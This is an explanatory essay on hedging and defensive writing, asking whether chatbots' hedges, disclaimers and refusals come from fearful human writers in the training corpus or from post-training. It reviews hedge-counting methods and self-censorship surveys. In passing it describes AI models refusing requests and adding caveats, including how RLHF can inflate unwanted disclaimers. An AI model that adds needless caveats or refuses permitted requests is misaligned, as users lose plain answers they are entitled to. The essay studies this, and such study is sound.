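# Defensive Writing on the Web and Hedging in Language Models

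## What hedging is, and how a model could learn it

Hedging is using words that weaken a writer's commitment to a claim. A person or chatbot asked whether aspirin affects blood clotting can answer plainly, "Aspirin slows clotting." They can add a hedge, "Aspirin probably slows clotting," or a disclaimer, "Aspirin slows clotting. Talk to your doctor before taking it."

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often produce both kinds of cautious text, and they also decline some requests outright. One explanation is that the models learned this caution from the people whose writing they were trained on, many of whom wrote in fear of hostile readers. A rival explanation is that it comes from the companies that build the models, which reward or prescribe caution later in training.

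A *hedge* is a word or phrase that weakens commitment to a claim, such as "perhaps" or "I think". A *booster*, such as "certainly", strengthens it. Some researchers call hedges weakeners and boosters strengtheners. A claim with neither is a *plain statement*. A *disclaimer* is a sentence that limits responsibility or warns the reader without changing the claim. For example, adding "see a doctor" after "aspirin slows clotting" doesn't change the claim about aspirin. A *refusal* is a reply that declines to do what the user asked, such as "I can't give medical advice."

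One of these kinds of caution can be wrong where another is right. In the aspirin answer, "probably" is a mistake because pharmacologists settled the matter long ago, but the advice to see a doctor may be sensible. Hedges, unlike disclaimers such as "talk to your doctor," can also be tested for *calibration*, the match between how sure a model sounds, or is, and how often it is right. If a model attaches "probably" to a hundred claims and about seventy turn out true, it is using the word accurately.

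### Real doubt and self-protection

The linguist George Lakoff (1973) gave the field its term in *Hedges*, where he used it for words that make things fuzzier or less fuzzy, which included some boosters. Later linguists narrowed the term. In *Prudence, Precision, and Politeness*, Ken Hyland (2005) says a hedge shows either a lack of commitment to the truth of a proposition or a wish not to express that commitment categorically. A writer who hedges may therefore be unsure, or may be entirely sure and prefer not to show it.

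Hyland gives hedges three functions in research articles. Writers use them to state a claim as precisely as the evidence allows ("X may cause Y" when nobody has shown that it does), to protect their reputation in case the claim turns out to be wrong, and to show respect for readers who have yet to accept it. He adds that it is often impossible to identify a single motive for a given hedge. Salager-Meyer's *I Think That Perhaps You Should* illustrates this with a conference paper in which the results "seem to suggest" that growing crops for export impoverishes poor countries. She shows that the phrase can be read either as leaving the writer room to retreat or as accurately reporting limited confidence. She also passes on the explanation that people hedge by convention, because journal editors would not take a wholly unhedged paper seriously.

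The same ambiguity occurs in medicine, where the stakes are higher. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites interviews in which clinicians described phrases such as "low suspicion" as medico-legal protection. But "low suspicion" of a tumour is also a probability judgement that the next doctor needs.

Emrik, a user of the EA Forum (a discussion site of the effective altruism movement), defined *defensive writing* in an October 2022 post as writing shaped more to prevent a bad impression of the author than to inform the reader. The forum's *Discussion norms* page lists the post. Emrik's smallest example is writing "I claim this is" instead of "this is", which makes the author look humbler but tells readers nothing new about the subject. Yet "in my opinion" can be useful if it tells readers how far to rely on the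 author. Whether a phrase is defensive therefore depends on the author's purpose, and no list of phrases can capture the definition. Besides hedges, disclaimers can be defensive, and so can showing off background reading or answering an objection that no sensible person would raise.

A defensive writer expects a *hostile reader*, real or imagined, who looks for grounds to attack. Some defensive writers go further and practise *self-censorship*, withholding or deleting something they would otherwise have said. Withheld or deleted text leaves no hedges to count, so the most frightened writers may be missing from the record altogether.

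In *Saying More Than They Know*, Bakhshi (2026) tried to tell honest doubt from display by wording alone. He separates "genuine" markers, which tie a claim to some evidence or degree of likelihood ("the biopsy suggests"), from "performed" ones, which sound uncertain but have no content, such as calling a topic "deeply nuanced" without naming a nuance. He compared 75 essays by human experts, 75 by non-experts and 75 by four language models. The model essays had 0.114 performed markers per sentence, compared with 0.057 for experts and 0.058 for non-experts. They had 0.242 genuine markers per sentence, fewer than the experts (0.283) but more than the non-experts (0.182).

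This is suggestive, but a language model did the labelling, and its labels were not fully checked against human coders. The prompts also told the models to acknowledge a counterargument and engage honestly with uncertainty, while the human essayists had no such instructions. Bakhshi thinks the instruction reduced performed hesitancy, but it could equally have increased it. An empty phrase may also be padding rather than self-protection.

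### How researchers count hedges

The usual method needs a list of hedge words, a program that finds them, and a division:

hedge rate = (number of hedges ÷ number of words) × 1,000

Hyland found 4,787 hedges in 56 research articles totaling about 330,000 words, or 14.6 per 1,000 words. The most common were "may", "would" and "possible". The rate ranged from 8.2 in electrical engineering to 20.0 in marketing. These are differences of *register*, a variety of language tied to a situation, such as encyclopedia prose, forum answers or research articles. Hyland had earlier found that hedges were almost three times more common in research articles than in textbooks from the same disciplines, because textbook authors mostly organize what experts already accept.

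Hedge counts must be divided by text length to be comparable. Philosophers in Hyland's corpus used almost four times as many hedges per paper as physicists, but their papers were also longer. Per 1,000 words, they used about twice as many (18.5 against 9.6).

The study by Zhou and colleagues has the same problem. They compared passages of AI-drafted medical notes with the clinicians' rewritten versions, and report that the number of hedging terms rose 49 per cent, from 6,990 to 10,381. But the rewritten passages were also longer, with a mean of 5.45 words per note section against 3.8. The rate was therefore about 29 hedging terms per 1,000 words before editing and about 30 after, which means the clinicians added hedges only slightly faster than they added other words.

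A list of hedge words can also cause miscounts. "May" expresses doubt in "the drug may help" and permission in "visitors may park here", and a program that ignores capitalization will also count the month. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) published an unusually careful list to measure how tentatively models explain their verdicts on everyday quarrels. It has twelve hedge entries, including "may" and "could", and seven boosters. Their program matches whole words, so "maybe" does not also count as "may", and it skips a match when a word like "not" comes just before it. They acknowledge that it still treats all senses of a word alike and only partly catches longer hedges such as "I'm not entirely sure, but".

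They also checked words that a broader list would have included. None of 200 sampled uses of "reasonable", "understandable" and "valid" was a hedge, although the words look tentative. "Your reaction is reasonable", for example, states a judgment. Counting these words would have added 1.6 to 4.3 false hedges per 1,000 words in their texts, a large error given that electrical engineers use only 8.2 real hedges per 1,000 words.

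Other lists of hedges are looser. Zhou and colleagues merged two older lists into one of 536 terms. Their reviewers then judged that 46 of these made a statement *more* certain ("definitely", "always") and that 104 made it neither more nor less certain. The merged list includes "or" and "if", and eight of the ten most common substitutions they found involve one of those two words. Researchers also disagree about which words count as hedges. "Would" is among Hyland's three most common hedges, but van Nuenen and Sachdeva left it out as merely hypothetical.

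Hedges are even harder to identify in speech. The coding scheme in *Training LLMs to Recognize Hedges in Spontaneous Narratives* (2024) counts "just" as a hedge except where it means "only", and "like" except where it is a verb or makes a comparison. It also counts endings, as in "circley" for something roughly circular, a word no dictionary of hedges would contain.

Hedging rates are therefore hard to compare when they come from different word lists. If the same list is used throughout, the errors partly cancel, provided the texts are of the same kind. Comparisons between chatbots and other writers are less likely to meet this condition because chatbots give so much advice. For example, a list that includes "could" would count "You could try restarting the router" as a hedge, even though it is a suggestion.

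### How a model picks up habits of writing

Developers build a chatbot in stages. In *pretraining*, they use a *pretraining corpus*, a huge collection of text that includes much of the web, to adjust a neural network until it predicts each word well from the words before it. (Strictly, it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) If "suggest" follows "our results" a third of the time in the corpus, training pushes the predicted probability of "suggest" after that phrase towards a third.

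The product is a *base model*, which continues documents. Given the first half of a forum answer, it will generate a plausible second half, with about as many hedges as people put in such answers. It learns to predict the same word, "perhaps," whether the writer was honestly in doubt or just afraid, except where the surrounding text differs. A model could therefore learn to write defensively even though it has nothing to defend.

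*Post-training* is all the training that turns a base model into an assistant. It commonly begins with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns to imitate example answers to prompts. *Preference training* follows, using judgements of which of two answers is better. One version is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which developers train a *reward model* on those judgements to score answers, then adjust the assistant to produce answers that score highly. Another version, *direct preference optimization* (DPO), trains the assistant directly on the judged pairs, without a separate reward model. Developers save *checkpoints*, which are copies of the model at particular points in training, and researchers with access to them can compare the model before and after each stage.

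Preference training can amplify a slight preference among raters. In the standard reward model, the odds that a rater prefers answer A to answer B equal e raised to the difference between their scores. Suppose raters prefer the aspirin answer with the doctor's warning 60 per cent of the time. The odds are then 1.5 to 1, so the scores differ by about 0.4. RLHF normally includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the penalty has weight β, then in theory the optimal model's odds of including the warning are the starting odds multiplied by e raised to 0.4/β. If β is 0.1, that factor is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. A model that included the warning in 10 per cent of its answers before training would include it in more than 85 per cent afterwards, even though raters preferred the answer without it 40 per cent of the time.

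### Splitting up a model's hedge rate

The quarrel over inheritance becomes clearer as a sum. For any *tuned* model, meaning one that has gone through post-training:

tuned rate = fearless human rate
+ (actual human rate − fearless human rate)
+ (base rate − actual human rate)
+ (tuned rate − base rate)

The fearless human rate is how often the same people, writing about the same things, would hedge if they expected no hostile reader. It is well above zero, since people would still hedge when they were unsure. The first bracket is the contribution of fear. The second bracket is the base model's error in reproducing how often its human sources hedge, which can come from imperfect learning or from the settings used to generate text. The last bracket is the change across post-training, which researchers have measured for both factual answers and ordinary prose.

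Everything on the right of the equation cancels except the tuned rate, so the equation holds for any numbers and explains nothing by itself. It is useful because it fixes which bracket "inherited" refers to. Any bracket can be negative. All four rates must come from the same list and the same kind of text. Disclaimers and refusals each need a separate sum, and for refusals a share of prompts makes more sense than a rate per 1,000 words.

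Nobody can observe the fearless rate, which is how often the same people would hedge if they had no hostile readers. Suppose human answers on a forum contain 12 hedges per 1,000 words, a base model's imitations contain 11, and a tuned model's answers contain 18. Post-training then accounts for a rise of 7. But the human 12 could be 4 hedges from honest doubt and 8 from fear, or 11 and 1, and measuring the models can't show which split is correct. That evidence has to come from the writers. Private or anonymous writing is an obvious stand-in, but people who write privately also write about different things and in a different register.

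### Why the last bracket is not simply "added"

The measurable rise in hedging across post-training could come from a model writing more often in a heavily hedged register it had already learned, rather than from caution that developers added. Suppose 90 per cent of a corpus is text with 5 hedges per 1,000 words and 10 per cent is text with 30. The corpus, and a base model that imitates it faithfully, will average 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 30 = 7.5. If post-training shifts the output so that 80 per cent is in the more hedged register, the average rises to 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 30 = 25.

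The hedge rate has more than tripled, and the last bracket is 17.5. The rate rose only because the proportions of the registers changed; within each register, the model hedges exactly as often as the people did. Real registers differ enough for this to matter. Based on Hyland's figures, switching from textbook prose to the prose of research articles would by itself nearly triple a model's hedge rate.

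In general the change across post-training has two parts. Write w for a register's share of the output before tuning and r for its hedge rate, with w′ and r′ for the same quantities afterwards. Summing over registers,

tuned rate − base rate = Σ (w′ − w) r + Σ w′ (r′ − r)

The first sum is the effect of changing registers, and the second is the effect of hedging more or less within them. In the example, the first sum is 17.5 and the second is zero. Changing the mix of registers alone can't raise the average above the rate of the most heavily hedged register in the corpus, so a tuned rate of 35 would mean that hedging had increased within at least one register.

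To estimate the second sum, researchers can hold the register constant, for example by having both models continue the same half-finished encyclopedia article. The estimate depends on how finely they divide registers. If they treat "cautious replies to strangers with medical questions" as a separate register, they can attribute nearly any increase to mixing, but with coarser categories much of the same increase would look like a new habit.

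Even when only the mixture changes, post-training causes the change. In the example, the developers are responsible for the model hedging at 25 instead of 7.5, and the human authors for what the hedging looks like.

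## Writers who expect a hostile reader

Researchers who want to know how much of people's hedging comes from fear have to study writers, starting with whom they think they are writing for. In *I tweet honestly, I tweet passionately*, Marwick and boyd (2010) used Twitter to ask users whom they imagined as their readers and which subjects they would not tweet about. They asked their own followers, people whose posts appeared in the site's public stream, the owners of the most-followed accounts, and some users with 1,000 to 15,000 followers. The 226 replies, from 181 users, show a range of attitudes but not how common each one is, because Marwick and boyd sought variety rather than a representative sample.

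Most people talk differently to a boss than to friends in a bar, but on Twitter both read the same sentence. Researchers call this merging of audiences *context collapse*. Marwick and boyd compare it to an older problem in broadcasting. The Black Power advocate Stokely Carmichael spoke in one style to Black audiences and another to white ones, but on television he had to pick. He kept the style he used with Black audiences, which alienated white viewers.

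Many of the Twitter users preferred not to alienate anyone. They wrote with the most sensitive reader in mind, typically a parent, a partner or a boss, whom Marwick and boyd call the *nightmare reader*. One respondent would not tweet anything unfit for a mother, an employer or a professor. Another became careful after a tweet brought threats of a lawsuit and lost work. Writers will leave out much the same things for a nightmare reader as for a hostile one, though a nightmare reader may not be hostile. A mother who reads her son's tweets, for example, is seldom looking for grounds to attack him.

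The main precaution these users described was not tweeting about sex, marital trouble, complaints about employers, religion or politics. They left these topics out rather than writing about them tentatively. Twitter allowed only 140 characters at the time, which left little room for caveats. Other respondents imagined no threat. They pictured a room full of friends or a fellow nerd, or said they tweeted for themselves.

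Some people still keep quiet online because they worry about how readers will react. In Index on Censorship's *UK's Gen Z are increasingly censoring themselves online* (2026), 18-year-old William Marsden says he doesn't comment on TikTok or Instagram because people he knows will see it, and some of them might take a joke the wrong way.

### Drafts that people typed and abandoned

Facebook has had data on text that people typed but didn't post, which most researchers never get. Das and Kramer (2013), in *Self-Censorship on Facebook*, analysed 17 days of this data from July 2012, covering 3.9 million English-speaking users in the US and the UK. They counted text as censored if a user typed at least five characters into the box for a post or comment and shared nothing within the next ten minutes. They recorded that the user had typed something, but not what the user typed.

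In those 17 days, 71 per cent of users withheld something at least once. Users abandoned 33 per cent of the posts they began and 13 per cent of the comments. Das and Kramer think these rates are probably too high, because the method produces false positives. Someone who stopped mid-sentence to answer the phone and posted the text 15 minutes later would count as having censored it.

People probably abandoned many of the drafts for reasons unrelated to hostile readers. Das and Kramer summarise a diary study by Sleeper and colleagues in which 18 Facebook users noted what they had thought of posting and why they hadn't. Some wanted to avoid an argument, which fits a fear of attack, or were afraid of giving offence, which perhaps does too. Others thought the post would be boring or wouldn't fit the way they presented themselves, or found it too much trouble to post from a phone.

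If context collapse makes people withhold posts, they should withhold more when they can't tell who will read them. The Facebook data only partly support this. Users abandoned 34 per cent of status updates, which any of their friends might see, compared with 25 per cent of posts on a particular friend's page. But they abandoned 38 per cent of their posts to groups, where they had a much better idea of the audience. Das and Kramer suggest that people doubted whether those posts were relevant to the group.

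Users with many separate circles of friends withheld more posts, as context collapse predicts, but users whose friends had varied politics withheld fewer, which is surprising if disagreement silences people. These are all correlations, and Das and Kramer make no causal claims.

The bigger limitation for explaining hedges is that the method can't detect them. If a user typed "The mayor is a crook", thought better of it, and two minutes later posted "I have some doubts about the mayor", Das and Kramer would have counted that as a shared post. Because they measured deletion, they couldn't distinguish a softened post from one the user never reconsidered.

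### Who says they would speak up

Researchers can at least ask people about their readers in surveys. *Social Media and the 'Spiral of Silence'* (Hampton, Rainie and colleagues, 2014) tested whether social media had weakened people's tendency to keep quiet when they think they hold a minority view. In August and September 2013, Pew Research Center asked 1,801 American adults how willing they would be to discuss Edward Snowden's revelations about government surveillance, a subject on which Americans were about evenly split. Of those surveyed, 1,076 used social networking sites (Pew Research Center, 2014).

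The main result was that 86 per cent would discuss the story in person, while 42 per cent of Facebook and Twitter users would post about it. This comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the 86 per cent includes anyone willing to talk in at least one of four places: a family dinner, a restaurant with friends, a community meeting or work. For any single place the figure was between 66 and 75 per cent, still far above the 43 per cent of Facebook users who would discuss it on Facebook. Of the people who wouldn't discuss the story anywhere in person, only 0.3 per cent would do so on social media.

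Facebook users who thought their network agreed with them had 1.91 times the odds of saying they would join in, and workers who thought their colleagues agreed had 2.92 times the odds. The difference in likelihood is smaller than these ratios suggest. If 40 per cent of people who expect disagreement would speak up, 1.91 times the odds would mean that 56 per cent of those who expect agreement would. About a fifth of Facebook users didn't know whether their network agreed with them, compared with 4 per cent of people asked about a spouse or partner. But 19 per cent didn't know what their coworkers thought, and 37 per cent didn't know about their neighbours.

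Hampton and colleagues didn't ask people why they would stay silent. They mention several possible reasons, such as fear of isolation, a wish to avoid pointless arguments, and worry that a future employer might find the post. They found that people who felt they knew a lot about the story, or had strong feelings about it, were more willing to talk. So some of the silent may simply have been unsure what they thought.

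More recent polls find many Americans holding back, but the pollsters ask such different questions that the results don't form a trend. *Fear of Speaking Out Online* (Calvert, 2025) reports an August 2025 Freedom Forum survey of 813 people, in which 65 per cent said they were afraid to speak freely, including 82 per cent of Generation Z and 58 per cent of baby boomers. On a narrower question, 27 per cent said they were afraid to post controversial thoughts online because the government might punish them.

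*Afraid to Speak, Afraid for Democracy* (The Steady State, 2026) summarises a poll released in May 2026 in which 54 per cent said they hesitated to express political views at work, online or in their communities. That figure would include someone who hesitates at work but not online. All of these surveys record what people say about their own behaviour, and none examines what they write.

### Surveillance and what people read

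The best attempt to isolate the effect of fear looked at reading rather than writing. A *chilling effect* occurs when people give up something lawful because they fear the consequences. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) used the Snowden leaks as a natural experiment. Newspapers began to publish Snowden's documents on 6 June 2013, and many people learned that the US National Security Agency might be collecting records of what they did online. Penney counted the monthly page views of 48 English Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014. The articles covered terrorism-related topics, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", which he chose from a list of keywords that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media.

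A simple average fell by about 19 per cent after the disclosures, but views could have been falling anyway. Penney therefore fitted a model that separates a sudden drop from a gradual trend:

monthly views = b₀ + b₁ × (months since the start) + b₂ × (0 before the disclosures, 1 after) + b₃ × (months since the disclosures)

Here b₁ is the trend before June 2013, b₂ is the immediate change in views, and b₃ is the change in the trend afterwards. The estimated b₂ was a drop of 995,085 views, over 30 per cent of the May total.

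One article, on Hamas, distorts this figure because its page views rose sharply during the Gaza conflicts of November 2012 and July 2014. It had 1.2 million views in July 2014, compared with about 72,000 in an ordinary month. Without that article, the immediate drop was just under 25 per cent. Views of English Wikipedia as a whole also dropped, by 15 per cent, which leaves about 10 percentage points that Penney's explanation could account for.

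Excluding the Hamas article matters even more for whether the effect lasted. With the article included, the trend after the disclosures was not significantly different from the trend before. When it is excluded, views rose by 41,421 a month before the disclosures and fell by 26,092 a month afterwards. Penney has a good reason to exclude the article, since a spike near the end of the series pulls the later trend upwards, but the evidence for a lasting chill depends on that choice.

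There are other reasons for caution. Penney asked 415 internet users how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was watching. Their average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, slightly towards the unlikely end. The earlier studies he reviews had mixed results. Marthews and Tucker found a 5 per cent fall in Google searches for sensitive terms after the disclosures, Preibusch found that changes in people's privacy behaviour faded quickly, and Hermstrüwer and Dickert found little sign of chilling in an experiment where people risked embarrassment online.

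Penney makes a decent case that fear of being watched changes behaviour. We can't learn much about wording from it, though, because readers can only open the page on dirty bombs or leave it closed, while writers can also choose to word something tentatively.

### Authors and their reviewers

Academic authors write for a reader whose job is to find fault. In peer review, a journal sends a manuscript to other specialists, usually anonymous, who advise whether to publish it. Kate Clancy, an anthropologist at the University of Illinois, described how this affected her own prose in Scientific American's *Defensive Scholarly Writing and Science Communication*. Reading the proofs of one of her papers, she found awkward wording she had added to appease a reviewer or to avoid insulting other scholars in her area. She had written one whole paragraph so that she wouldn't forget to cite anybody, and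 had severely limited her conclusions because researchers who overstate their findings "get blasted".

This is the clearest first-hand account of a writer adding qualifications out of fear, but it is one author's testimony, and some of her examples suggest a different motive. She wrote several clumsy paragraphs about methods so that readers would know exactly what her data could and couldn't support. A limited conclusion can also be both accurate and defensive.

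Clancy also writes defensively on her blog, where she tries to anticipate how readers will respond, but she finds that defensiveness there mostly pushes her to be clearer. Her prose differs between the two places even though she worries about critics in both. She suspects she is less afraid on the blog because she needs the professorship more than the blog.

The closest thing to a measurement is a survey by the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), an American organisation that campaigns for free speech. *Silence in the Classroom* (Honeycutt, 2024) reports answers from 6,269 faculty members at 55 US colleges and universities. About 35 per cent said they had recently toned down their writing for fear of causing controversy. Researchers asked social scientists the same question at the end of the McCarthy era, and 9 per cent said they had. The two groups aren't strictly comparable,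 since the recent one includes faculty from every discipline.

"Toned down" refers to something the faculty members wrote, unlike the polls about speaking freely, but it could mean several things. A historian might change "the policy failed" to "the policy may have failed", replace "disastrous" with "unsuccessful", or cut the paragraph. Only the first change adds a hedge. Honeycutt also found that 40 per cent worried that a misunderstanding of something they had said or done might damage their reputation, and a caveat that rules out a misreading is an obvious precaution.

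Counts of hedges in research articles can't show how much of this comes from fear. Hyland's contrast between research articles and textbooks fits Clancy's account, but it could also arise because articles make less certain claims. A better test would compare the same manuscripts before and after review. If reviewers are the cause, authors should add hedges even where the evidence for a claim hasn't changed. This test would miss hedges that authors included before submission with reviewers in mind, and Clancy's account suggests there are many of those.

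### The EA Forum's arms race

Writers on the EA Forum publish without an editor, but other users vote their posts and comments up or down. Under Emrik's post on defensive writing, one commenter suspected that readers downvoted her when she didn't make her modesty obvious. She described the forum as an arms race of humble writing, in which a plainly worded idea looks worse next to humbly worded ones.

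Readers judge a writer's modesty by comparison with other writers. Suppose the average post has 10 hedges per 1,000 words, and a writer who uses 15 seems modest. Once everybody uses 15, that number seems ordinary, and a writer who stays at 10 seems arrogant. Each writer had a good reason to add hedges, but when they all do, their posts get longer and nobody seems more modest than before.

Emrik makes a similar argument about disclaimers. If writers on a touchy subject routinely deny holding some repugnant view, the first to omit the denial looks suspicious, so the custom can continue even if nobody on the forum ever held the view.

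One person can't easily leave such a race. The commenter said she cared too much about her arguments to risk them by writing plainly, and that as a woman she half expected people to find her unlikeable even when she tried to be modest. Emrik admitted to writing defensively too when the message seemed important enough, knowing that it made the problem worse. The commenter's best idea was to write plainly in minor comments and so lower the average level of defensiveness.

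Emrik and the commenter disagreed about whether humble wording burdens readers or writers. Emrik thinks it burdens readers, because they have to read words that only serve the author's image. The commenter pointed out that if readers take in an argument more easily when it sounds humble, the wording helps them, and the writer has the extra work of producing it.

Other commenters defended caveats. One wanted authors who make strong claims to say whether they were experts who had researched the matter or beginners who had just thought of it, and suggested stating this once at the top. The same commenter sometimes added qualifications to rule out everything except the intended meaning, which looks defensive but helps the reader. Another warned that confidence is a tool of con men. Later events supported that warning. One participant in the discussion had wanted to encourage boldness until there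 were twice as many people like Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022 and whom a jury later convicted of fraud.

These replies weaken the case against caveats more than they weaken the arms-race argument. A hedge can start out informative and lose its value when everyone has to use it. If both experts and beginners write "I'm not an expert, but", the phrase no longer helps readers tell them apart. If the arms-race argument is right, hedging on the forum should have increased over the years, and humble posts should get more votes than plain ones of the same quality. Someone could check both predictions, but the commenters had only their own experience to go on.

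### What fear leaves in a corpus

Fearful writers may also stay silent or publicly express an opinion they don't hold, two responses that Morales and Samahita distinguish. FIRE describes a survey of more than 19,000 American adults by the think tank Populace, in which 61 per cent admitted to censoring themselves for fear of offending others. Populace also compared people's private beliefs with their public statements on sensitive topics and found that some misrepresented what they believed. Such false statements may contain no hedges, because someone pretending to agree with the majority has little reason to sound doubtful.

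People can also keep talking, but out of public view. *Why Don't We Post (Like We Used To)?* (Sarmiento, Cotton and colleagues, 2024) studied 127 teenagers in South Korea, Spain and the UK in 2023, using diaries, interviews with groups of friends, and observation in places where teenagers gather. Many had empty public profiles. They shared things privately or in forms that soon disappeared, and what they did leave up was often hard for outsiders to interpret, such as blurry photos, vague usernames and in-jokes. One Spanish participant said she didn't want to publish anything because anyone could see it.

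Two of the five authors worked for Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and the paper presents empty profiles as a deliberate way of using social media rather than a withdrawal from it. The distinction hardly matters to anyone collecting public text, because the conversation is missing either way.

Most of these researchers recorded some form of silence, and none counted hedges. Honeycutt's question about toned-down writing comes closest to measuring a change in wording.

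| Response to fear | Evidence | What remains in public text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Say nothing | Hampton and colleagues, Index on Censorship | Nothing |
| Delete a draft | Das and Kramer | Nothing |
| Avoid a subject | Marwick and boyd | Text on safer subjects |
| Go private or become cryptic | Sarmiento and colleagues | Little, and hard to interpret |
| Misstate one's view | FIRE | A claim that looks sincere |
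| Tone down the writing | Honeycutt | Milder text, possibly with more hedges |

So the step from "people are afraid" to "their text is full of hedges" doesn't follow, and fear could even reduce hedging. Suppose 100 people have something to say about a subject and would each write the same amount. Fifty are bold and use 5 hedges per 1,000 words. The other fifty are cautious and use 20, even with nothing to fear. Together they would average 12.5. Now a hostile reader appears. Forty of the cautious people go silent, and the ten who carry on raise their rate to 25. The average of what they and the bold people publish is

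(50 × 5 + 10 × 25) ÷ 60 ≈ 8.3

The hedge rate of the public text fell by a third, even though every frightened person who kept writing hedged more. Forty people stopped writing, which lowered the average rate by 5, to 7.5. Fear of the hostile reader then raised the average for the remaining sixty by about 0.8. A model trained on this text would learn from a group that was bolder than the population, even though some of the group's hedges came from fear.

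The result depends on the assumption that the people who go silent would have hedged most. The survey by Hampton and colleagues gives this some support. People who felt less informed and had weaker opinions were less willing to join in, and they presumably have more honest doubt to express. But other silent people may be quite sure of their views. Honeycutt found that 55 per cent of conservative faculty at least occasionally hid their political views to keep their jobs, compared with 17 per cent of liberals, and nothing suggests that the conservatives held those views less firmly. If silent people are as sure as everyone else, losing them doesn't change the hedge rate, and the only remaining effect is the extra hedging by people who keep writing.

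A large majority of U.S. social media users post little or nothing about politics. Pew Research Center's *70% of U.S. social media users never or rarely post or share* lists fear of being attacked, and of having their posts used against them, among their reasons.

Whether people hedge or stay silent probably depends on what they would lose by staying silent. A Facebook user can abandon a draft and lose nothing, but an academic who abandons a paper loses a publication and some chance of a job or tenure, so the academic adds qualifications and submits it. EA Forum users with an idea they think is important are in a similar position. If this is right, fear of hostile readers will have led to more hedging in research articles and in forums where people are trying to persuade each other than in casual social media posts, where it will mostly have kept people from posting.

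## Counts of hedges in dated text and across kinds of web page

Linguists have counted hedges in academic journals across several decades, and most of their counts went down. If the web made writers more defensive, hedges should have become more common since the early 1990s, at least where people can't protect themselves by keeping quiet. Journals are one such place because researchers have to publish.

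### Hedges in research articles since 1960

The steepest recent fall in hedging is in the journal Science. In *Promoting research by reducing uncertainty in academic writing*, Yao, Wei and Wang (2023) counted hedges in the full text of its research articles from 1997 to 2021. According to a Science news report quoted in Behind the Black's *Scientists increasingly put politics over uncertainty in their research papers*, the researchers searched more than 2,600 articles for about 50 terms, such as "could", "seem" and "approximately". Authors used 11.6 of these per 1,000 words in 1997 and 6.7 in 2021, a fall of about 42 per cent. A word count can't show that politics caused the fall, as the blog's headline claims.

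Other linguists have compared separate fields. Hyland and Jiang (2016), in *Change of attitude?*, searched 360 articles from leading journals in four fields, published in 1965, 1985 and 2015, and checked every match by hand. Yang and Guo (2025), in *"We find that…" changing patterns of epistemic positioning in research writing*, did much the same with 240 articles from four other fields, published in 1960, 1990 and 2020. The later interval in each study is the relevant one here, because the web opened to the public in the early 1990s.

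| Articles | Years | Change in hedges per word | Counted by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Science | 1997–2021 | −42% | Yao and colleagues |
| Education | 1990–2020 | −30% | Yang and Guo |
| History | 1990–2020 | −26% | Yang and Guo |
| Applied linguistics | 1985–2015 | −24% | Hyland and Jiang |
| Physics | 1990–2020 | −10% (not significant) | Yang and Guo |
| Mechanical engineering | 1990–2020 | −8% (not significant) | Yang and Guo |
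| Sociology | 1985–2015 | about 0 | Hyland and Jiang |
| Electrical engineering | 1985–2015 | +3% | Hyland and Jiang |
| Biology | 1985–2015 | +12% | Hyland and Jiang |

The percentages are safer to compare than the underlying rates because the word lists differ. Yang and Guo, for example, started from a list of more than 200 hedges and boosters, while the list in the Science study had about 50 terms.

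Much of the decline came before the web. Hedges in sociology fell by 21 per cent between 1965 and 1985 and then stopped falling. In physics and mechanical engineering they fell by a third between 1960 and 1990 and by little afterwards. In education and history, however, the sharpest drop came after 1990, which makes it harder to argue that the web halted the decline in the other fields. *The Wax and Wane of the Authorial Stance in Applied Linguistics Articles*, a count of 416 articles from 2000 to 2020, also reports a decline in hedges, though the effect was small.

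Studies of academic writing disagree on whether hedges have become more or less common. In their review of earlier work, Yang and Guo cite Poole and colleagues, who found that hedges declined in biochemistry articles between 1972 and 2017, and Deng and colleagues, who found that they increased in science dissertations between 1966 and 2016. They also cite a study of applied linguistics abstracts in which hedges had recently increased, although hedges in the field's full articles were falling.

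Medicine has by far the largest sample. Bas's *Scientific writing in health and medicine is more direct and attention-grabbing* describes a study by Hohmann and colleagues of nearly 21 million English abstracts from 1950 to 2021. In the 1950s almost one word in 100 was a hedge, and the rate has since nearly halved. Gilson Volpato, a specialist in scientific writing whom Bas interviewed, objected that the researchers did not separate the papers by field or quality. The mix of papers in the database could therefore have changed along with the prose.

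These counts end by 2021, before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (Miletić and Falk, 2026) found that word use in language-technology papers shifted after that release, so counts of newer papers partly measure what chatbots write.

### Measuring doubt without a word list

A word list can miss doubt expressed in other ways, so a falling count might only mean that authors changed their vocabulary. In *Measuring and Analyzing Subjective Uncertainty in Scientific Communications*, Shao and Sourati (2025) labelled 949 sentences from life-science papers by hand for how certain they sound, then compared five scoring methods against those labels. Two models that other researchers had trained on human judgements of certainty came closest. They clearly beat a list of 540 hedges, and also beat GPT-4.

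Shao and Sourati then applied the better of the two models to the concluding sentences of more than 20 million abstracts from ten fields, published between 1910 and 2021. They found no trend common to all ten fields. Biologists sounded markedly less certain after 1970, and social scientists slowly came to sound more certain after 1980. In physics, computer science and other heavily mathematical fields, certainty rose from 1960 to 1980 and then levelled off.

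The biology result agrees with Hyland and Jiang's count, in which biologists hedged more, and disagrees with the counts for biochemistry and medicine. It may also be partly due to the scoring method. Shao and Sourati gave each abstract the score of its least certain concluding sentence, on the reasonable view that one doubtful sentence shows a lack of confidence. But an abstract with four concluding sentences has more chances to include a doubtful one than an abstract with two. If biologists' abstracts got longer, their scores would have dropped even if their sentences were no more tentative.

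Academic writing gives little support to the idea that hedging grew with the web. Biology comes closest to an exception, but the change there started two decades before the web.

### Why academics hedge less

Yao and colleagues suggest that authors drop hedges to promote their research. As evidence, they report that hedging in Science fell as academic writing in general became more positive. But any two things that changed steadily over the same 25 years will be correlated, even if they are unrelated.

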